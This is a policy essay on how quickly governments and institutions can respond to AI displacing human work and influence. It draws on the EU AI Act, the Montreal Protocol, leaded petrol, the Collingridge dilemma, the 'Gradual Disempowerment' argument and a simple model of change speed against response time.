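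China saved time in a different way, by letting a regulator issue binding rules without a parliamentary vote, one of the slowest stages. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules took effect that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. According to Zhang and colleagues, the rules require providers of systems that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They add that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. People who fear losing political influence to AI may not want to save time by skipping a parliamentary vote.

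The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, is the usual example of a fast international response, but governments signed it 13 years after scientists warned of the danger. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments signed the treaty 28 months later, in September 1987. It came into force in January 1989, more than 14 years after the 1974 warning.

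The longer count is fairer to the idea of response time, because governments had clearly noticed the problem before 1985. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Several things then made the last 28 months productive:

- Governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, so they already had a forum and a legal framework.
- A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, came to support international limits in 1986.
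- Chemists had promising substitutes, which the same companies could sell.
- The treaty began with modest cuts, and its members could tighten them by a vote without negotiating a new treaty. They soon decided to phase CFCs out completely.

The ozone hole's own contribution is less clear. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators set it aside because scientists had not yet established its cause. The hole may still have changed the political mood.

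Only some of these advantages carry over to AI displacement. A few companies build the leading models, so regulators know whom to approach. But millions of employers decide whether to use the models, and those that save money with them have no alternative that would save as much. Scientists could measure ozone, whereas governments have no agreed measure of how much influence people have lost. There is no general convention on displacement to build on, although data protection and employment law might provide a start within a country.

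### Whether old law already covers new technology

Some legal scholars think the pacing problem is exaggerated. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared "cyberlaw" with a "law of the horse". Courts decide cases about the sale of horses, their care and the injuries they cause with the ordinary law of contracts and negligence. He thought courts could treat cases about computers the same way. Currie and colleagues reject this view for AI. They argue that its opacity, autonomy and effects across whole systems create risks that general principles do not handle well.

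Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, makes a more limited objection in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). She argues that most new technology causes no legal difficulty because general rules already apply to it. Fraud law, for example, covers fraud committed with a chatbot. Difficulties arise in four kinds of case: people may want the law to restrict or encourage something newly possible, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may lose its purpose. On this view, whether the law has kept up can only be judged rule by rule, by naming the rule that fails and explaining how.

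The Italian case supports this correction, and so does the fact that anti-discrimination laws apply to an employer whether a manager or a model rejects the applicant. Courts can also extend old rules to new situations. Marchant and colleagues discuss legal scholar Guido Calabresi's proposal to let judges revise outdated statutes, although that would fit poorly with the role of judges in many countries.

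General law is much less useful against displacement, because most displacement is legal. An employer who stops hiring junior staff usually breaks no rule, and neither does a voter who follows a chatbot's advice or a council that accepts whatever its software drafts. In Bennett Moses's terms, these are cases where people may want to restrict something newly possible, so a court usually has no existing prohibition to apply. Some countries do require employers to consult workers before large dismissals, but those rules do not apply when a firm shrinks by not hiring.

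### Whether AI can speed up the response

Institutions might respond faster by using AI themselves. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to help write and revise its laws, and expected this to make lawmaking 70 per cent faster. Britain's government has built a tool called Consult to sort replies to public consultations, which could save time for officials who spend weeks reading thousands of replies.

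The time AI can save a legislature depends on how much of the process is desk work. Suppose a quarter of the AI Act's 80 months went on reading, drafting and checking, and AI made that work ten times faster. The 20 months of desk work would shrink to two, and the total would fall to 62. If AI did the work instantly, the total would still be 60 months, or 15 doublings. The quarter is an invented figure, but whatever the true share, negotiators would still have to agree and companies would still need time to adapt.

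AI could help more with enforcement. An inspector with a good AI system could check every loan a bank refused last year instead of a sample of fifty, and better tools might have helped finish the technical standards that delayed the AI Act. But companies and lobbyists have the same tools and may use them to file more objections, which could cancel out the time an agency saves by reading them faster.

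Legislators who let AI draft and assess their laws would respond to displacement faster, but they would also hand over some of the influence that the laws are supposed to protect. They would give up little of it by using AI to sort letters, but could give up a great deal by letting it decide which objections matter.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

Gaikwad and colleagues record whether each measure is in effect, enacted but not yet applicable, advisory, proposed or absent. Classifying the main AI measures in a similar way in December 2026 shows how much of the recent activity was binding.

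| Status | Measures |
|---|---|
| In effect | California's SB 53, the EU's duties for general-purpose models, China's rules for generative AI |
| Enacted but not yet applicable | The EU's high-risk duties, New York's RAISE Act, the audits in Illinois's SB 315 |
| Voluntary | The White House accord |
| Announced without published terms | American and Chinese "joint guardrails" |
| Proposed | The FRONTIER Act and other bills in Congress |

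The heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord with President Trump in September, only about two months after the Hugging Face attack. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about internal and external auditors, though it left open the possibility of later regulation. It may improve how the companies behave, but nobody can take a company to court for ignoring it.

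Talks between the United States and China had produced even less that outsiders could check. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and the US government announced a channel for discussing incidents. In late November Trump said he had agreed to "joint guardrails" with China but did not say what they were, according to the Utah news outlet KSL.

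Local voters produced firmer results in November, when they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Ballot measures let voters bypass a divided legislature, so they are one of the quickest ways to turn public alarm into law. But opposition to data centres is largely about electricity, water and land. After a measure passes, a developer can still build in another county, and a local firm can still replace its clerks with a model that runs in another state. These measures could slow AI's growth if enough places passed them, but they do not directly protect anyone from displacement.

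By 16 September 2026, two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that day that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. That week, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). An approaching election can thus leave legislators little time to act in the months after a shock, when they are most willing to do so.

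The election may make a law more likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

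But Democrats cannot pass most laws alone. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so they would need four Republicans. Trump has resisted measures that could hold back the industry, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and no Democrat defected, an override would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Some Republicans support AI legislation, but Democrats would have to keep their bills acceptable to those Republicans.

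The FRONTIER Act shows how hard that could be. The bill, introduced in June 2026 with support from both parties, would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lau and colleagues cite a report that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was strengthening the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The stronger version would do more, but it might not get enough votes to pass.

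AP reports that lawmakers also had not settled whether to create a new Senate committee for AI or whether federal rules should override state ones. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Whether federal rules override state ones matters a great deal for response time. Zhang and colleagues point out that generally only an act of Congress can override state AI laws, so a weak federal law could undo stronger state measures already in force.

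Congress may act first on chip exports. After a November scandal about Nvidia's dealings with China, House leaders of both parties supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip sales. Members already had several export bills ready, and Congress passes a defence bill every year. This is an example of Kingdon's policy window, but the export bills address competition with China rather than displacement.

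States may again respond faster than the federal government. The elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, and many winning candidates had promised action on data centres or surveillance. Even if Congress passed a bill, federal agencies would need to be able to enforce it. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how staff and budget cuts have weakened the federal cybersecurity agency, and whether the government's twice-renamed AI testing centre still has the capacity and independence to do its work.

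Few of the leading federal proposals deal with displacement. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund for retraining workers and for grants to employers who keep them, which could soften displacement without preventing it. He and Republican Senator Mike Rounds support the Economy of the Future Commission Act, which would set up a commission to identify ways to help workers as AI changes the job market. If Congress passed that bill in 2027, the commission would still have to decide what to recommend, and Congress would then have to draft and pass another law.

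## Finding when displacement becomes hard to reverse

A commission on AI and jobs can help workers only if it reports while employers can still undo the changes it studies. In the bank example, this became impossible in year 12, when the banks had let go everyone who could assess a loan by hand. Real displacements rarely have such a clear cutoff date. They can become hard to reverse long before they are complete, because each loss may weaken the people who would have to oppose the next one. By 2026 governments and savers had become more dependent on the success of AI companies, but there was little evidence that employers or public bodies had lost the ability to work without AI.

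### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

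One of his cases was lead in petrol, also the subject of a thesis he supervised (McEvoy, 1979). In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Leaded petrol went on sale two years later. Refiners then built their plants around it, and would have needed costlier processing to make equally good fuel without lead. Carmakers designed more powerful engines that knocked on ordinary unleaded petrol, so motorists could not simply switch.

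The few companies that profited were also well organised, while most of the many people who breathed the fumes were unaware of the danger. According to Kovarik's *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, industry executives falsely claimed there was no alternative, and scientists willing to support the industry received funding. The researcher Robert Kehoe became the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

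Leaded petrol fits only half of the dilemma well, because the danger was known early. In 1924 refinery workers died violently insane after lead poisoning. The next year many experts warned of the likely harm to health at a one-day hearing, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. One of the experts, the physiologist Yandell Henderson, expected the harm to grow "so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Despite these warnings, Kovarik finds that fifty years passed before scientists, courts or regulators had any influence. Some knowledge was missing because the industry paid to create doubt, so earlier evidence does not guarantee an earlier response.

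The end of leaded petrol shows that entrenchment can be reversed. In the 1970s American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust fumes, and lead ruined the platinum inside them. Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* describes the fuel companies' intense fight to keep their additives. But another powerful industry now needed unleaded petrol, and refiners had to supply it.

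People's habits, as well as companies' profits, can make a technology hard to remove. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, distinguishes entrenchment through interest groups from entrenchment through social norms. If borrowers come to expect a loan decision within seconds, they may object to a return to human loan officers even if no bank lobbies against it.

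### What later scholars changed

Genus and Stirling complain that many people cite Collingridge's dilemma but few engage with the rest of his work. He thought control was possible, and he wanted societies to choose technologies with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. He also identified obstacles to control besides entrenchment. Competition can lead everyone to improve one technology instead of exploring others. Experts who work for a technology's owners tend to be too optimistic about it. Very large projects save money while they work but are slow and expensive to change.

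He also described a "hedging circle" in energy policy. Planners built power stations in case demand grew, consumers adjusted to the extra supply, and the resulting demand seemed to prove the planners right. AI could follow the same course if companies build data centres for expected customers and then fill them by selling AI services cheaply. The investment would have caused part of the growth in use, so that growth would be weak evidence that people already needed the services.

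Genus and Stirling mainly criticize Collingridge's treatment of power. He wanted the people a technology affects to take part in decisions about it, but he didn't explain how to identify them or how they could prevail against richer opponents. Some critics also think he separated technology too sharply from society. Genus and Stirling therefore treat entrenchment as a lack of agency as well as of information, and propose judging innovation by how open, inclusive and reversible it is now, without waiting to learn its outcomes. They admit that this is hard to combine with urgent, large-scale change. For displacement, their point about agency matters most, because people who lose their roles may also lose their say in whether to restore them.

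There is also evidence that the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation in rich democracies and finds that regulators often start late but catch up. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before countries cut their emissions. The argument for regulation usually becomes easier to win as the harm grows and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it.

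That record is less reassuring about AI displacement. The article finds that regulators have had more trouble with risks that depend on how people and politicians respond to an innovation, and with diffuse, poorly defined capabilities. AI displacement has both features. Catching up also works only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. People did not lose their votes, savings or jobs because of dirty cars, so they could campaign for clean air as effectively in 1970 as in 1950.

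### What speed does to both halves of the dilemma

Faster change makes its effects visible sooner but also creates dependence sooner. The window for correction grows if the visible effects come forward by more than the dependence does, and shrinks if they come forward by less. The table shows how different kinds of acceleration would affect that window in the bank example.

| Pace | Public notices | Change becomes entrenched | Window |
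|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Year 4 | Year 12 | 8 years |
| Both come two years sooner | Year 2 | Year 10 | 8 years |
| Every step takes half as long | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |
| Evidence comes forward more | Year 1 | Year 11 | 10 years |

The third case is the natural starting assumption. Because entrenchment comes later than noticing, halving both times brings entrenchment forward by six years but noticing by only two, and the window between them halves. Anyone who thinks speed helps must therefore explain why evidence would accelerate more than dependence.

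Rapid AI change might help societies notice and resist displacement. If a million people start using a system in the same month, a harm that affects one user in ten thousand shows up quickly. A sudden change is also easier to notice than a gradual one of the same size. And some forms of dependence on AI grow slowly, however good the technology is. A hospital whose building, contracts and insurance are all set up for human doctors cannot replace them in a year.

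Other effects take a fixed time to appear. Children who learn to write with AI this year will not take their first jobs for a decade or more, and faster adoption won't make that evidence arrive sooner. But a firm can start using AI on computers it already owns, whereas refiners needed new plants to change their fuel. A firm can also dismiss a department much faster than it can train a replacement. These differences suggest that faster adoption of AI will often leave less time to notice displacement while it can still be reversed, though not in every occupation.

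### The argument from gradual disempowerment

Collingridge mostly explained why a society would find it costly to give up a technology. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that the society may also lose its power to decide. They argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever tries to seize power and every system does what its users ask. The argument runs as follows:

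1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture survives only if people pass it on.
2. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These methods work better when the institution depends on the people who use them.
3. AI offers a cheaper substitute for human work and judgement. Companies and governments that refuse it fall behind those that accept it.
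4. As institutions need people less, they lose less by ignoring them, and may follow other incentives, such as profit or military strength, even where these harm people.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others, so people can't rely on one institution to protect them from the rest.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and that consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Most consumers have money to spend because somebody pays them to work. If AI did that work, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want, unless governments redistributed income on a scale they have never attempted.

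The paper compares AI's effect on states with that of oil. Political scientists call a government that gets most of its income from sources such as oil a "rentier state". It can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. It could also use AI to replace police officers and soldiers, who can now refuse an order.

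Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers eventually died out. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an idea going without many human believers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect cultural gains to hide a loss of influence. They compare the future of human culture with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their communities have little influence over the states they live in.

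Displacement is hard to stop because it spreads from one area to another. Suppose AI takes so many jobs that the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on the payments, and a later government could cut them with little loss of revenue because it no longer relies on taxing workers. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of that money persuading politicians and the public to let them continue.

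Kulveit and colleagues make a theoretical argument. They do not measure how much influence people have lost or estimate how long the process would take, and they leave identifying the point of no return as a question for research. Their argument also assumes that AI will eventually outperform people at nearly everything institutions need. If people remain necessary for even a modest range of essential work, they keep some of their bargaining power.

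### How displacement weakens resistance

A strike shows how the point of no return could come early. Suppose a bank's loan officers demand that it keep enough staff to lend by hand, which would cost the bank $3 million. When people do all the work, a strike costs the bank $150,000 a day, and the union can afford to strike for 30 days. It can therefore threaten a loss of $4.5 million, and the bank would do better to agree. If AI can carry on a share *a* of the work during a strike, the union can threaten a loss of only

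30 × $150,000 × (1 − *a*) = $4.5 million × (1 − *a*).

This falls to $3 million when *a* is one third. Beyond that point, the bank would rather wait out the strike than meet the officers' demand, even though people still do most of the work. The officers could have won the same demand a few years earlier, but they had less reason to make it then.

The figures are invented, and union members can also resist by voting, taking the bank to court or persuading customers to leave. But displacement can weaken several of these methods at once, because a smaller union also collects less in fees and matters less to politicians. Displacement may then become hard to reverse because fewer people are left to oppose it, even if going back is technically no harder than before.

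People may also stop investing in the skills that would give them bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues expect students and employers to spend less on training for work that they think AI will soon do. If enough people cut back for this reason, the resulting shortage of skilled workers gives employers another reason to use AI. The prediction can therefore help cause the displacement, even if AI could not yet do the work well enough when people made it.

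### Objections

One objection is that people would keep their legal powers. Voters could tax AI companies, and shareholders would benefit as the companies grew. Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about ownership with an example from the researcher Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocracy could block legislation through the House of Lords until 1911. The example suggests that ownership does not protect power forever, and also that legal rights can survive for generations after their economic basis has weakened.

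Norway also supports the objection. Its democracy has remained secure despite large oil revenues, probably because it was established long before the country found oil. Most of the countries that lead in AI, apart from China, are also established democracies. But oil did not replace Norway's workers, officials or soldiers, so its government still needs its citizens in those roles. The rentier comparison may overstate AI's effect if it changes only a government's revenue, and understate it if AI also replaces the people the government relies on.

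Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that formal powers would matter as much. Politicians might still vote on every law while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. That would be a real loss of influence, but voters would still have a way to reverse it as long as they could elect someone who rejected the advice.

Another objection is that people who lose their roles will notice and fight back. The AP-NORC poll and the local votes against data centres showed signs of this in 2026. Kulveit and colleagues reply that weakness in one institution makes it harder to use the others to fight back, and that prosperity could hide what was happening. In a simple model they present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers in that model would be most content shortly before they lost their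 bargaining power. The evidence so far favours the objection, because opposition has grown while people still have the means to act on it, but it does not show whether opposition would be as effective after large losses.

Another objection is that many of the worst seizures of power in history were quick and open. Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933, and by the end of March he could make laws without parliament. People worried about losing power might therefore do better to watch generals and presidents than the software used in offices.

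But quick seizures of power also need people to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government. Many civil servants refused to work for it, a general strike shut down the city, and the rebels gave up within days. If machines could have run the ministries and the power stations, the rebels would not have needed the officials or the strikers. Gradual displacement could therefore make a sudden seizure easier. The historical objection is still a useful warning that entrenchment could happen in a week, after years in which every statistic moved slowly.

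### Signs to watch for

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure lost influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Those measures would show how far displacement had gone, but researchers would need other signs to judge whether people could still undo it.

| Sign | How to check | Why it makes reversal harder |
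|---|---|---|
| Lost skills | Test how well staff work without the AI | Retraining takes years and needs teachers |
| No manual fallback | Switch the system off for a day | Stopping would interrupt essential services |
| Public revenue and savings tied to AI firms | Estimate what a fall in their value would cost budgets and pensions | Voters and governments lose money if they restrict the firms |
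| Political spending | Add up contributions from AI companies and investors | Candidates who want restrictions face richer opponents |

None of these signs proves entrenchment. A country could lose a skill it will never need again, or tolerate heavy lobbying and still pass strict laws. The signs would be more worrying together, because a government trying to reverse a displacement would have to find the staff, keep services running, accept the financial loss and win the next election.

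### Skills and fallbacks

The clearest evidence that people can lose skills to AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it to find growths in the bowel. Experienced doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

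The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors might also recover quickly with practice. But the centres had been using AI for only a few months, which suggests skills can weaken much faster than a workforce retires.

Most of the American evidence on jobs concerns reduced hiring, which displaces workers more slowly than dismissals do. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found affects only young workers, so employers still have their experienced staff. If careers last forty years and an employer whose staff are evenly spread across ages stops hiring, it still has three-quarters of them after ten years. They could train beginners if the employer resumed hiring. An employer that dismissed its whole department would lose that option at once. The evidence up to mid-2026 therefore suggests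 that employers could still reverse the displacement, although each year without beginners would leave a gap in experienced staff that they would notice a decade later.

Few organisations publicly test their manual fallbacks, so there is less evidence about them. Regular payments continued during the attack on Britain's benefits system, so the department's essential work did not depend on its websites. But the attack doesn't show how the department would cope if it lost any AI it uses to make decisions.

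OpenAI's September pause is a more direct test. For a few weeks, the company stopped using its most capable models with tools, which it could hardly have done if it had been unable to function without them, though its researchers could presumably fall back on older models. The pause doesn't show that the company would be willing to stop for good. A month later, its researchers were using more AI than ever, although part of the increase since September may just reflect the end of the pause.

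### Investment, public revenue and savings

AI investment had become important to the American economy by 2025. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of the country's output in the first half of that year but 92 per cent of its growth. The 92 per cent figure overstates how much the economy depended on AI. It includes ordinary computers and software, and the United States imports much of the equipment, so buying it adds less to the country's output. Furman also noted that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom, so other industries would have grown more.

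The dependence persisted in early 2026. In January the International Monetary Fund reported that American investment in information technology had reached its highest share of output since 2001. It estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, could take about 0.4 percentage points off global growth. A government determined to restrict AI could afford that slowdown, which would be painful but far from a depression. But ministers are more likely to hesitate, because the slowdown would come before the next election and the benefit might not come until after it.

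Some governments have a direct interest in the success of the companies they regulate, because it raises tax revenue. In November 2025, California's Legislative Analyst's Office reported that enthusiasm for AI was raising stock prices and, through them, the state's income-tax receipts, and warned that this might not last. California passed SB 53 despite this interest, so it evidently could regulate an industry that helped fund its schools. But SB 53 cost developers little, and a law that threatened their profits would be a harder test of the state's ability to regulate them.

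Ordinary savers have a similar interest, often without choosing it. Many pension schemes hold funds that buy shares in every large listed company in proportion to its value, so a rise in AI shares automatically increases their members' stake in AI. A clerk who loses her job to AI may see her pension grow because other employers are also replacing staff with AI. For most people a wage is worth far more than the gain on a pension, but the pension could still make them less willing to support strict limits on AI.

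This kind of dependence protects AI companies more than it protects any particular displacement. A rule that banks must employ people who can overrule a model would hardly affect the value of a data centre. The equipment also doesn't last very long. Large technology companies typically write off their servers over about five or six years, so they must keep deciding whether to buy more, whereas a refinery or a motorway commits its owners for decades. If demand for AI fell, much of the investment would lose its value within a few years, and some of the political pressure to protect it would fade.

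### Political spending

AI companies and their investors are also spending heavily on American elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It supports replacing state AI rules with national ones. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI law called the RAISE Act. Other legislators could see that sponsoring such a law might draw well-funded opposition.

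The industry is divided, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. As with leaded petrol, disagreement between powerful companies may allow regulation that the public could not win alone. But Anthropic also sells AI to employers, so it is a more natural ally against dangerous models than against job displacement.

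The success of the data-centre measures in November suggests that this money had not yet settled the outcome. But those were prominent contests over an issue people could see from their own homes. Companies usually have more influence over legal details that few voters follow, such as whether a bank must keep staff who know how to lend without a machine.

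## Comparing the speeds: when faster change helps and when it hurts

When change is faster, people notice a displacement earlier, but it also becomes entrenched earlier. A small model can show when that helps and when it hurts. Its numbers are invented, so it illustrates how these times interact and is not a finding about AI.

### A small model

Let displacement be the percentage of some set of roles, such as lending decisions in one country, that AI systems have taken over. It starts at zero and grows by *r* percentage points a year. The outcome depends on four other quantities:

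- *d*, the number of points displacement must move before people notice it
- *M*, the number of years back that people compare the present with
- *X*, the level at which displacement becomes entrenched
- *L*, the response time in years

In *M* years displacement grows by *rM* points. People notice only if that is at least *d*, so

*r* ≥ *d*/*M*.

If they notice at all, they do so when displacement reaches *d*, in year *d*/*r*. Entrenchment follows in year *X*/*r*. The window for correction is the difference, (*X* − *d*)/*r*, and the response arrives in time only if *L* is shorter than that:

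*r* < (*X* − *d*)/*L*.

Suppose people notice displacement only if it rises by 5 points within five years, roughly the span of memory in the study of weather and Twitter. Suppose also that displacement becomes entrenched at 50 points and that a response takes six years, slightly less than the time between the EU AI Act's proposal and the start of its main duties. Correction then works only if displacement grows by at least 1 point a year, so that people notice it, and by less than 7.5 points a year, so that the response comes before entrenchment.

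| Growth per year | People notice | Entrenchment | Window | Response arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | Never | Year 5,000 | None | Never |
| 1 point | Year 5 | Year 50 | 45 years | 39 years early |
| 3 points | Year 1.7 | Year 16.7 | 15 years | 9 years early |
| 7.5 points | Year 0.7 | Year 6.7 | 6 years | Just as the change becomes entrenched |
| 15 points | Year 0.3 | Year 3.3 | 3 years | 3 years late |

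In this model, faster change helps only when it raises the rate from below 1 point a year, which nobody notices, to above that threshold. Any further increase leaves people less time to respond, so the safest change in the table is the slowest one they can still notice. The hopeful argument is right about a change as slow as the disappearance of the Neanderthals, but it doesn't show that a ten-year displacement is safer than a forty-year one. Fifty points over forty years is 1.25 points a year, which people in the model already notice.

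There may also be no workable speed. The lower limit is below the upper one only if *X* is greater than *d*(1 + *L*/*M*), which is 11 points here. If displacement became entrenched at 10 points, any change fast enough to notice would be too fast to correct.

### How much alarm would have to shorten the response

The model so far assumes that a response takes six years however frightened people are. Those who think speed helps would dispute this, since a frightened legislature may cancel its recess. Let response time depend on speed, and write it *L*(*r*). The condition for success becomes

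*r* × *L*(*r*) < *X* − *d*.

The left side is the number of points displacement gains while the society prepares its response. If displacement gains 3 points a year and the response takes six years, the total is 18 points. If the speed doubles to 6 points a year and alarm cuts the response time to four years, the total rises to 24 points despite the faster response. At that speed, the society is better off than before only if it responds in less than three years. In general, faster change helps only if response time falls by a larger factor than speed rises.

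In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If everything sped up in exact proportion, including people's thinking, the same history would happen faster. In the small model, *r* would rise tenfold, *L* would fall to a tenth, and their product would not change.

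MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people and institutions would not speed up as much as technology. They compare the result to a century in which technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress to make decisions worse unless people prepare, but they do not claim it would be worse overall, because it could also bring cures and wealth sooner.

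Some steps take a minimum time even in an emergency. The American drug regulator must normally announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may be why its meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. To include such a minimum in the model, suppose that two years of the response cannot be shortened and the rest shrinks in proportion to the speed:

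*L*(*r*) = 2 + 12/*r*.

At 3 points a year, this gives the same six years as before. At 15 points, it gives 2.8 years, so the response arrives about two months early instead of three years late. Alarm can therefore make a large difference, but *r* × *L*(*r*) is now 2*r* + 12, which still rises with speed and passes 45 at 16.5 points a year. If the delay has any fixed minimum, alarm lets the response keep up with faster change only up to a limit, and slower change always leaves more room.

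Past responses give little evidence that response time falls more than proportionally as AI change speeds up. Italy acted on ChatGPT within four months mainly because it already had a data protection law. A country can prepare in this way before anyone is alarmed, and doing so would help at any speed of change.

### When displacement compounds

Displacement could also double at regular intervals instead of gaining the same number of points each year. Growing tenfold, from 5 to 50 points, takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings. That is about 6.6 years if displacement doubles every two years and 3.3 years if it doubles every year. A response that takes six years would arrive more than seven months early in the first case and nearly three years late in the second. One year before entrenchment, displacement that doubles yearly would be at only 25 points.

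The COVID-19 epidemic shows how much harm a short delay can do when growth compounds. England recorded its first death on 5 March 2020 and went into full lockdown on 23 March. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, reconstructed the epidemic from deaths, hospital records, test results and antibody surveys. They then reran their model with the lockdown a week earlier or later.

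| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in the first wave | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March | 48,600 | – |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Starting the lockdown a week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives, while waiting another week would have caused about 84,000 more deaths. When the lockdown ended mattered much less. Keeping it for two more weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December.

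*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses another model to estimate that locking down a week earlier would have saved about 34,000 lives by 1 June. It also estimates that the country could have left full lockdown after 35 days instead of 69. The two models' estimates of lives saved differ by nearly half, but both are very large for a difference of one week.

England's government acted 18 days after the first death, far sooner than any legislature has acted on AI. But these figures do not transfer to AI displacement. An infected person directly infects others, whereas a bank that replaces its loan officers does not automatically make other banks do the same. A late lockdown also still worked, so the epidemic had nothing quite like entrenchment. And Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave. The English case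 is good evidence about delay during exponential growth, but AI displacement may not grow that way, since use of AI by American firms has risen by a fairly steady number of percentage points a year.

The most likely source of compounding is AI research itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that better AI could speed up AI progress without any growth in staff or computing power only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up after models had gained about 16 points. That figure is probably too high, but even it implies a gain of only about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

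Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the figure is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also think it might at first be limited to tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Capability could then compound for years in some fields while displacement grew slowly in others.

### What changes when the assumptions change

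The lower speed limit depends on how far back people remember, and records can extend that. If a statistical office gets people to compare the present with fifty years ago instead of five, they can notice a change of 0.1 points a year, a tenth of the earlier limit.

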